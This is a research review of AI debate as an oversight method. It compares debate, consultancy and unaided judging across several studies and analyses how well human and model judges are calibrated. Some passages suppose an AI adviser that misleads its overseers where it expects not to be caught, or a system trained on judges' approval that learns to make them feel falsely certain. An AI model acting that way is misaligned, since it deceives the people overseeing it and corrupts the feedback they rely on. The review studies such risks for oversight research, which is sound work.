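It might still make sense to stage a debate about harder material. Michael and colleagues discuss a related choice in law between courts where opposing lawyers present the evidence and courts where a neutral magistrate gathers it. An AI system could serve as the magistrate only if its makers had trained it to seek the truth, which is the problem that debate is supposed to solve. A keyword search avoids this difficulty because it isn't designed to favour either side, but it would probably miss evidence that takes understanding to recognise.

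Whichever explanation is right, the positive results apply to questions where debaters can show the judge evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was true, and a judge who had never read the original couldn't tell. They add that a stronger model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source, so it would have no quote to support them.

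## Does debate help judges who see everything the debaters see?

Debate helps judges less when they can see everything the debaters see than when they can't see the text, and it makes some of them less accurate. Judges are usually still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but often no more accurate than when they answer the question alone.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Two were QuALITY and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third was GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, for which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer.

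In five text-only tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One used GPQA again, without the explanation. MMLU consists of high school and college exam questions, and TruthfulQA of questions likely to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. In GSM8KQA, the judge picks which of two short programs solves a school maths problem. In PrOntoQA, the judge reads a list of invented facts and picks which of two chains of reasoning is valid. The judge also saw everything in the ninth task, MMMU, which has college-level questions that combine text and images.

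Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. At each turn, it wrote four arguments and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so on MMMU the judge was the same model as the debaters.

Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on every type of task, though the evidence is thinner for images. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse there in their main text, but report in an appendix that its difference from debate did not have a low p-value. Against the unaided baseline, the result depended on the judge:

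| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden | Images, nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The hidden-text column extends the QuALITY results to two more datasets and a different family of debaters. There too, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did better with the raw text than with a strong model's arguments about it.

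For tasks where judges saw everything the debaters saw, Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. That seems reasonable, although they reached this interpretation after seeing the results. Of the two remaining judges, one showed a small gain from debate and the other showed no clear gain. A p-value of 0.037 is modest evidence when it is the only favourable one among four comparisons.

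Persuasive arguments for the wrong answer may explain why debate made a capable judge worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that another cause is models' unfamiliarity with judging debates, since developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly. They expect that training models as judges would help. None of the simpler changes they tried improved accuracy significantly. Showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking it to reason in writing before its verdict either lowered accuracy or had no effect. They guess that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning focuses less on the better reasoning in the transcript. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting one debater see the other's latest argument before replying.

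They also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had given the wrong verdict, half from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 mistakes were the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge then missed. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had chosen a reading that supported it. Another two mistakes happened because the debater with the right answer argued poorly.

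In the hidden-text debates, a wrong verdict most often followed a mistake by the debater with the right answer. On the logic problems, however, the judge was given the decisive criticism and didn't use it. A better debater would do little to help such a judge. The sample is small and includes only failures, but a 2026 experiment described below found the same weakness in some newer judges.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

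Debate's most consistent advantage is over consultancy, but consultancy may be a weak baseline. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, even if it would get nearly every question right on its own.

Suppose the adviser is right on a share $p$ of questions. Let $R$ be the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right and $W$ the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong. Then

$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = pR + (1-p)W$$

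Ordinary consultancy fixes $p$ at one half. Debate accuracy, $D$, has no such setting, because each answer always has a defender. If $R$ is higher than $W$, we can make consultancy look better by raising $p$, and the two protocols draw level at

$$p^* = \frac{D - W}{R - W}$$

Michael and colleagues' human debates give a rough example. Wrong advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time, so $W$ is 60%. If half the advisers were wrong, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% with advisers implies that $R$ is about 88%. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, so the break-even point is $24/28$, or about 86%. On these figures, an adviser who was right more often than that would have helped the judges more than debate did.

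The calculation assumes that $R$ and $W$ stay the same when the adviser becomes more reliable, but they might not. An adviser that chooses its own answer will make most of its mistakes on hard questions, where the judge is least likely to notice them.

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when the adviser picks its own side. They used open consultancy, which they adopted from a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger, and added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer and the opponent has to defend the other. They reused existing sessions for both, asking Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and keeping the sessions in which the adviser or protagonist had defended the answer Gemini gave. Gemini's answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions where nothing was hidden, and 71% of the image questions.

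Consultancy was much harder for debate to beat once the adviser could choose which answer to argue for. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did worse in open debate. Much of this is because advisers argued for the correct answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed them would have scored 88%.

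Overall accuracy conceals a large difference between the protocols, however. In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they caught far more of the wrong answers, at the cost of rejecting more of the right ones. If a judge rejects a share $c$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones, it does better than blind agreement only when

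$$(1-p)\,c > p\,f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 88% accuracy, the ratio on the right is about 7.3, so a judge who caught half of the wrong answers would have to reject fewer than 7% of the correct ones to improve on that accuracy. At 71%, the ratio falls to about 2.4, so debate has more room to help when the stronger model makes more mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues think catching wrong answers matters most in training. If the judge approves whatever answer the system already tends to give, training will reinforce the system's mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer open debate even where its overall accuracy is lower, although a judge who rejects many right answers also gives poor feedback.

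They also confirmed the suspicion about hard questions, finding that judges did worse with an adviser who had chosen a wrong answer than with one told to defend a wrong answer. This lowers $W$ and raises the break-even point, which favours debate.

Which version of consultancy is the better baseline depends on the purpose. The assigned version tests whether judges can cope with an adviser who may be lying on any question, and the open version tests whether they can cope with an honest one who is sometimes mistaken. We learn little from the assigned version about how much debate would improve on today's practice, because today's models are not wrong half the time. But open consultancy would be too easy a test for a system that is usually right and misleads its overseers only where it expects not to be caught.

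### Non-programmers judging code

A team at New York University used consultancy to check whether its experiment was valid. It wanted a wider gap in ability between judges and debaters than two language models could provide, so in 2024 it asked people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. The judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. Judges saw everything the debaters saw and could use a search engine, but they couldn't follow the code themselves.

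The team ran two pilots with five people who had already judged for Khan and colleagues. Each person judged two debates and two consultancies per pilot, so each pilot had ten of each. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones.

The team dropped the project because the models couldn't make a competent case for the wrong output on easy code, and debaters on both sides made too many mistakes on hard code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed every such hint. They also gave the debater arguing for the wrong output an execution record that another copy of the model had altered to support that output, but the debater still made obvious errors.

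Judges did so well in consultancy that the team concluded the setting was invalid. If the adviser can't fool judges, debate has nothing to correct. The team therefore did not count the pilots as evidence against debate, and ten sessions per protocol would have been too few to show much anyway. Judges also visited fewer than one website per session on average, though they had a search engine. Real overseers would presumably look up more.

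The problem also arises outside code. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have weakened whichever side had to argue for a falsehood. If so, their judges had an easier task than judges facing a determined liar would.

### A critic who may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided the problem by not asking anyone to lie. A strong model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. Neither can change its position afterwards. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

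The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with automatic tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge sees the full problem and solution. The judge's verdicts can be scored because software can check whether each solution is right.

Elasky and colleagues measure judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Call a correct solution that the judge accepts a true positive (TP), a wrong one it accepts a false positive (FP), a correct one it rejects a false negative (FN) and a wrong one it rejects a true negative (TN). F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that they compute separately for the two kinds of solution and then average:

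$$F_1^{\text{correct}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1^{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

This choice addresses the same 88% problem as before, because a judge gets a good macro-F1 only by recognising both correct and wrong solutions. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70%. Its macro-F1 is only 0.41, the average of an F1 of 0.82 on correct solutions and zero on wrong ones.

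| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Share each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 over open consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
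| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) |

The first three gains are all statistically significant, and they are large compared with any that Kenton and colleagues found over a judge working alone. But the baseline here is a judge with an adviser, and an adviser who defends a wrong solution can leave the judge worse off than having no adviser.

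Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. Without a critic it rejected too many correct solutions, and with one its largest change in raw numbers was accepting more of them. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances worse in training, because rewarding a flawed solution teaches the system that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a sound one only withholds a reward.

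They attribute the split between successful and unsuccessful pairings to two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who had seen only the problem and the solution. The critic had a clear lead in the three successful pairings. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the lead was 0.7 points, and with gpt-oss-20B, the critic was slightly worse than the judge.

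In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this gap can't explain any differences between the pairings. The strong models solved 60–74% of the problems and could correctly assess 76–91% of solutions. A critic can be good at checking solutions and still not help a judge who is just as good at it.

The other condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. A critic might give an input on which the program fails, or point to an example grid that breaks the proposed rule. The judge can work through that case or just report that the critic disagreed. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges' written reasoning for this kind of checking, counting only correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges checked in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and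 from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges did less of their own checking once someone else had given an opinion, rather like the judge that ignored correct objections in the 2024 logic debates.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the team calls the link with the critic's lead a hypothesis that its data support. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also involved the more capable models, and two of the three were on ARC-AGI-2, where the judges could solve few of the puzzles themselves. General ability might explain the results about as well. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the prompt. In the first Qwen pairing, the gain fell from 14 points to 7.3 under a simpler prompt because the judge did better in consultancy.

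A deeper limitation is that the successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so an overseer who ignored the judge and accepted the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. That is acceptable if the critic is honest, and nothing in this experiment required it to be dishonest. Its mistakes were mostly missed faults, and few were objections to sound solutions. But the 2018 proposal was meant for debaters who might deceive, and these debates don't show whether a judge who checks claims can resist a stronger critic that invents them.

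Further argument after the critic's opening statement added nothing measurable. Judges who saw only the openings scored the same, within the margin of error, as those who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairings the two gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On code, replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't match the gain from debate, so that gain probably doesn't come just from using more computation. Elasky and colleagues recommend labelling answers with a routine that uses less computation, in which the judge sees a solution and one critique. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

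This fits the earlier finding that extra rounds seldom help, but it is more favorable to the theory behind debate. Unlike the debaters in a single simultaneous round, the critic has read the solution before it speaks, so its opening can refute it. The proposer's reply and any later turns seem unnecessary.

### People and models judging unfamiliar facts

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two kinds of judge directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the government either banned supersonic passenger flights, holding back an existing market, or paid for exploratory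 research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde's commercial service and the other replied that nobody can ban what doesn't functionally exist. The debates used no source text or verified quotations. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it, so each judge's first choice serves as their own unaided baseline.

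Among the 92 people who judged debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among another 80 who judged consultancies instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started nearly nine points below 50%, so part of its gain could be due to chance, since people who are guessing will tend to score closer to 50% if they guess again. The individual changes suggest that this accounts for only a minor part of the gain. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. If people had been equally likely to switch whether they started right or wrong, we would expect about 13 or 14 of those 23 to switch to the true statement, a net gain of about four instead of fifteen.

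Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Debate leads by nine points on the two groups' final scores, with a rough 95% interval of −6 to +24. It leads by 19 points on how much each group changed, with an interval of about 2 to 36, but the debate group's low start increases that lead. Two other groups also read debates and gave individual verdicts before talking to anyone. They began near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across the three groups, a gain of about ten points is a better estimate than sixteen.

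Judges' accuracy depended heavily on their starting beliefs. Before seeing the specific statements, judges said whether they believed, for example, that supersonic aircraft existed. Those who were right about the general topic ended at 70% accuracy. Those who were wrong improved much more, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to eight language models. The next table shows the results for models with no special instructions, alongside the people's results. The last column gives the relative change in the share of wrong verdicts.

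| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value | Change in wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 | +43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 | +45% |
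| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 | +30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 | +90% |

The contrast in the paper's title oversimplifies these results. The five commercial models started between 85% and 93%, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this left little room for improvement, and a model that starts at 93% can't gain 16 points. Debate removed a larger share of GPT-5.2's mistakes than of the people's. The same was true of Gemini 3 Flash, though it had only 14 mistakes to begin with. Carro and colleagues also note that the gap in ability between Claude Opus 4.5 and the commercial judges was narrow, so these may not be good examples of weak judges.

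Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse with debate, and a ceiling effect can't explain that. It did no better with a single adviser (consultancy), when its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy for this judge, contrary to the 2024 pattern.

To create room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also instructed half of the model judges to hold a true belief about the general topic and the other half to hold a false one, which brought average starting accuracy close to 50%. After the debate, accuracy rose by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, both significant gains. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on average.

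The averages include some odd results. GPT-5.2 benefited from debate when it had no instructions, but when it was told to hold a false belief, its score fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The wording of the instructions may be responsible. They told the model to respond "authentically" from its assigned view, set its general knowledge aside, and change its mind only if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may just have been following them. Carro and colleagues accept that some of these results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs. We should therefore put little weight on the instructed judges when comparing models with people.

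The better evidence for the title comes from the three small open models. They started at 68% to 74% without any instructions, which left plenty of room to improve, but all three lost accuracy, although only Gemma's loss was statistically significant. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second, and Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. Each model judged both orders, and the scores in the table average them. Llama seems to have gained from debate in one order and lost badly in the other, so these models were responding to the position of the arguments about as much as to their content.

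Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges, who knew nothing about the story, gained so much from debate. It also fits Elasky and colleagues' results, in which judges gained only from critics who could see something the judges couldn't. On both accounts, a judge who already knows most of what the debaters know should gain little from debate.

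On this view, the judges in the 2026 experiment didn't really share all the debater's information. They saw the same two statements as Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus also had what it had learned about Concorde and black holes, and the judges weren't allowed to look anything up. That resembles a debate about a hidden text, except that nobody could verify a quotation. These judges' final accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 84% and 88% for human judges who could rely on verified quotes from a story. The questions, judges and debaters all differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing quotes. A fairer comparison of people and models would use questions on which both start near 50% without being told what to believe, and would let some of the judges check the debaters' facts.

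## Does human judges' confidence track whether they are right?

In three studies that compared confident verdicts with the rest, human judges were right more often when they were more confident. It is less clear whether their stated percentages match how often they were right. After a debate, Khan and colleagues' judges were right more often than their stated confidence implied. In other experiments, judges were overconfident, most of all when they were nearly certain.

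This matters because some debates won't settle the question, since the arguments may be too long or tangled for the judge to check even when both debaters know which of them is right. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge in that position will report doubt rather than make a confident mistake. That depends on judges recognizing when they can't check the arguments.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

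Michael and colleagues' judges earned the logarithmic score, less a charge for extra rounds:

$$S = \log_2 p^* - 0.05\,t$$

where $p^*$ is the probability they had given the correct answer when they stopped, and $t$ is the number of times they had asked to continue. Before they committed themselves, the screen showed the score they would get if either answer turned out to be correct. The team ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour, however well they did.

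The charge for extra rounds doesn't depend on the stated probability, so only the logarithm affects what a judge should report. Suppose a judge believes an answer is correct with probability $q$ but says $c$. On average, the misreport costs

$$D(q\,\|\,c) = q\log_2\frac{q}{c} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-c}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $c = q$ and positive otherwise. A judge who is right 88% of the time loses about 0.05 by reporting 95% confidence, roughly the penalty for one more round. The same judge would lose 0.28 by reporting 99%, so the rule penalizes unjustified near-certainty much more than mild overconfidence.

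The team chose the penalty of 0.05 per round with a fairly confident judge in mind. If a further round justified moving from 90% to 92% confidence, it would be worth about 0.07, so the judge would still benefit from continuing.

A leaderboard can undermine this incentive, because a judge who wants first place may gain by exaggerating. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight debates all right. With that record, a judge who always said 99% would average about −0.01 before the penalty for rounds, while one who honestly said 90% would average −0.15. Exaggerating therefore often wins first place, even though it lowers a judge's expected score. The team asked its judges to maximise their average scores, so this is only a possible source of overconfidence.

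### Confident mistakes

Judges were best calibrated in debates between people, where the expected calibration error of their final verdicts was 0.11. The error was 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three settings. The last column below gives the score a judge with the same accuracy and number of rounds would have earned if they had always stated that accuracy as their confidence.

| Setting | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score | Score at constant confidence |
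| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.77 |
| Consultancy with a person | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 | −1.03 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 | −0.93 |

In three of the four settings, the average score was below −1, the score a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. These judges were right at least 74% of the time, so they had clearly learned something from the arguments. But the points they lost for using extra rounds and for being too confident in wrong answers outweighed that gain.

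The last column shows that judges in every setting would have scored better if they had given the same confidence for every verdict. Varying confidence should help, because a judge can be more confident on easy questions, but here confident mistakes lowered the scores more than confident correct verdicts raised them. A few such mistakes can have this effect under a logarithmic score, because a wrong verdict at 99% confidence scores −6.6. The result therefore reflects the judges' worst errors more than their typical ones.

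Michael and colleagues' calibration curves show that judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range in all four settings. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with a person. When judges of debates between people were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time, only four percentage points more often than they were overall.

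Because these curves use the probabilities from every turn, longer sessions count more, and successive probabilities from the same judge are not independent. Only the final probability affected the judge's score. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misreport the earlier ones, but the debaters could see each probability, so a judge might have understated an opinion to draw out more evidence.

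The calibration errors in the table avoid these problems because they come from final verdicts only, but they are partly noise. The measure averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, ignoring their direction, so chance alone makes it positive. If verdicts were spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated judge would typically show an error of about 0.06 over 154 debates and 0.07 over 96 consultancies. The difference between the errors for debate (0.11) and consultancy (0.17) is therefore more informative than either figure, and it favours debate.

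### Judges who doubted themselves too much

Khan and colleagues found instead that human judges were underconfident in debates between language models. Judges could report between 55% and 95% confidence in the answer they chose. When they only read the debate, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Judges were right in about 88% of these debates overall, so the third of verdicts that fell below the threshold must have been right about 77% of the time, although the judges' confidence in them was only between 55% and 75%. Discarding those verdicts would remove about two thirds of the mistakes, but also many correct answers from underconfident judges.

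Judges' selective accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy at every confidence threshold, and their Brier scores were lower. Both differences also appeared when Khan and colleagues combined the main test with their preliminary experiments (3,315 verdicts in all). They conclude that debate makes judges better calibrated, but neither comparison establishes this.

Accuracy alone could account for a large difference in Brier scores. Perfectly calibrated judges who never varied their confidence would score 0.106 in debate, where the reported accuracy was 88%, and 0.172 in consultancy, where it was 78%.

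Judges could even have been better calibrated on average in consultancies than in debates. They were right about ten points more often in debates but only slightly more confident. If, to use invented figures, their confidence averaged 80% in debates and 78% in consultancies, it was eight points below their accuracy in debates and equal to it in consultancies. Underconfidence in debates therefore complicates the claim, because a fall in accuracy can bring it closer to the judges' confidence.

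A judge in consultancy can appear calibrated on average without knowing whether the adviser is defending the right answer, because too much doubt of good advisers can offset too much trust in bad ones. Judges' Brier scores were similar to those in debate when the adviser defended the right answer, but varied greatly from judge to judge when the adviser defended the wrong one.

The 95% limit on reported confidence may make judges who were certain look underconfident. But it can't explain why verdicts given with less than 75% confidence were right so often, since those judges were free to choose a higher number.

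### Why did the two studies disagree near certainty?

The difference in scales can explain at most part of the disagreement. Michael and colleagues' judges could go above 95%, but their verdicts at 95% or more were right only 88% of the time, so they would have been overconfident even if all those verdicts had been recorded as 95%.

Feedback and incentives should have produced the opposite result. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session and scored them with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes, while Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after the initial training to prevent further learning. But the 19 people in Michael and colleagues' study averaged only about 22 of the 413 sessions each, and only about eight of those were debates between people. In eight debates, a judge who is wrong in one of every eight or nine confident verdicts might have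 one such mistake to learn from, or none.

The debaters' skill might matter too, since competitive debaters may be better at making a false answer seem certain. But Michael and colleagues' judges were also overconfident near certainty when the debater was GPT-4, which lied clumsily. If skilled persuasion were the cause, confident mistakes should have been more likely in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used a stronger model and a method for choosing persuasive arguments.

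Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the questions. Doubtful official answers limited accuracy in Michael and colleagues' study to about 92.5%, so a judge who understood every debate perfectly and said 97% each time would have looked overconfident by four or five points. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had called answerable and unambiguous, and they checked each question and pair of answers by hand before giving them to people. Clearer questions with more reliable answers would make confident verdicts correct more often, even if people judged the same way.

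The rule for ending a debate is another likely cause, since only Michael and colleagues let judges stop when they liked. Real judges sometimes misread arguments, so a judge who stops on feeling sure will sometimes stop just when a misleading argument has made the strongest impression. An ideal reasoner could stop at any point without becoming overconfident. Michael and colleagues' judges often stopped too soon, perhaps because another round took time and effort that the scoring rule didn't include.

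Question quality and the stopping rule seem better explanations than incentives or feedback, but the evidence for both is indirect. Researchers could test the stopping rule by requiring one more round after judges choose to end the debate, then comparing the judges' calibration before and after that round.

### Judges who begin with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had prior views on the topic, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In the study, 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. They were overconfident after both, especially above 80%, but their Brier score was better after debate (0.231) than after consultancy (0.335). Accuracy explains only part of this gap. Judges were right 70.1%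 of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. If they had always stated those percentages as their confidence, they would have scored 0.210 and 0.240, so miscalibration must have contributed at least 0.021 to the debate score and 0.095 to the consultancy score. This is better evidence that debate improves calibration than Khan and colleagues' comparison. However, the ratings may not be true probabilities, because some people rated their initial confidence below 40 out of 100 for an answer they had chosen from two, when the probability of the likelier answer should be at least 50%.

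Rahman and colleagues also found that among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% in consultancy and 9.9% in debate. Among sceptics who were right both times, it rose by 10.4% in consultancy and 16.7% in debate. After a debate, people abandoned 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those held with high confidence. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident before a debate gained about four points more accuracy than the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

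A judge's prior view may be about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right, and had them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. The arguments did not respond to each other, so this was at most a single round of debate. Participants who read the arguments had a worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329 (p = 0.006). They were right slightly more often, 73% of the time compared with 69%, so lower accuracy can't explain the worse score.

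The score doesn't show whether these participants had become too confident or too doubtful. But they did move less toward the answer the model gave when asked directly, which was correct for three-quarters of the questions. Seeing a case for both sides may have made them doubt good advice as well as bad. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

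Most debate experiments don't tell the judge which answer the AI would favour. In practice, an overseer might know or guess this, and would probably have some opinion of the AI's ability. Good calibration among neutral judges answering questions about short stories is therefore weak evidence that such an overseer would be well calibrated.

### Setting a threshold

Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". This is not strictly a probability scale, because a judge guessing between two statements might reasonably choose 0, even though the chosen statement would have a 50% probability of being right. We therefore can't treat a gap between the ratings and accuracy as a measure of calibration. We can still use the ratings to rank the verdicts, and selective accuracy requires only a ranking.

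More confident verdicts were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate on the statements they judged, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Accuracy was 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence rating of at least 75, and 75.0% for those rated at least 85, which made up only 27.6% of the total. Verdicts rated below 85 were correct about 56% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

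| Study | All verdicts right | Threshold | Right above the threshold | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, debates between people | 84% | 95% | 88% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, debates without questions | 88% | 75% | 94% | 65% |
| Carro and colleagues | 61.3% | 85 out of 100 | 75.0% | 27.6% |

The 75.0% has a rough 95% interval of 64% to 86%, because it is based on only about 60 verdicts at the top threshold. That count is an estimate from Carro and colleagues' percentages, which imply a pool of about 220 people. Still, the difference from the verdicts below the threshold is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

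A supervisor could not rely on a confidence threshold from one task to decide which verdicts to accept on another. When judges' confidence was 75 or above, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time and Carro and colleagues' judges 74% of the time. To choose a threshold for a new task, a supervisor would need similar questions with known answers, which will be hardest to obtain where the AI system knows far more than its overseers.

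Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when the arguments inflate it. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, people became more confident after hearing a single adviser, but no more accurate. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest the same danger. A system trained on approval from such judges could learn to make them feel certain, and a confidence threshold would then let through the mistakes the system hid best.

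### Combining several judges' verdicts

When several judges answer the same question, researchers can also use the judges' confidence to weight their verdicts. Khan and colleagues had four to eight verdicts per question under each protocol and tried four ways of combining them: taking the most confident verdict, counting votes, adding up the confidence placed in each answer, and squaring each confidence before adding so that strong opinions counted for more. All four methods raised accuracy, and the two that added up confidence did best. Adding up the unsquared confidence raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%.

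Most of this gain would probably have come without the confidence ratings. If every question were equally hard and judges made mistakes independently, three judges who are each right 88% of the time would produce a correct majority 96% of the time, and five would do so 98.6% of the time. The observed range is close to these figures, which suggests that different people reading different transcripts seldom made the same mistake. But the test set had only 47 questions, so 98% means 46 correct answers, and one more mistake would lower the figure to 96%. These results are therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

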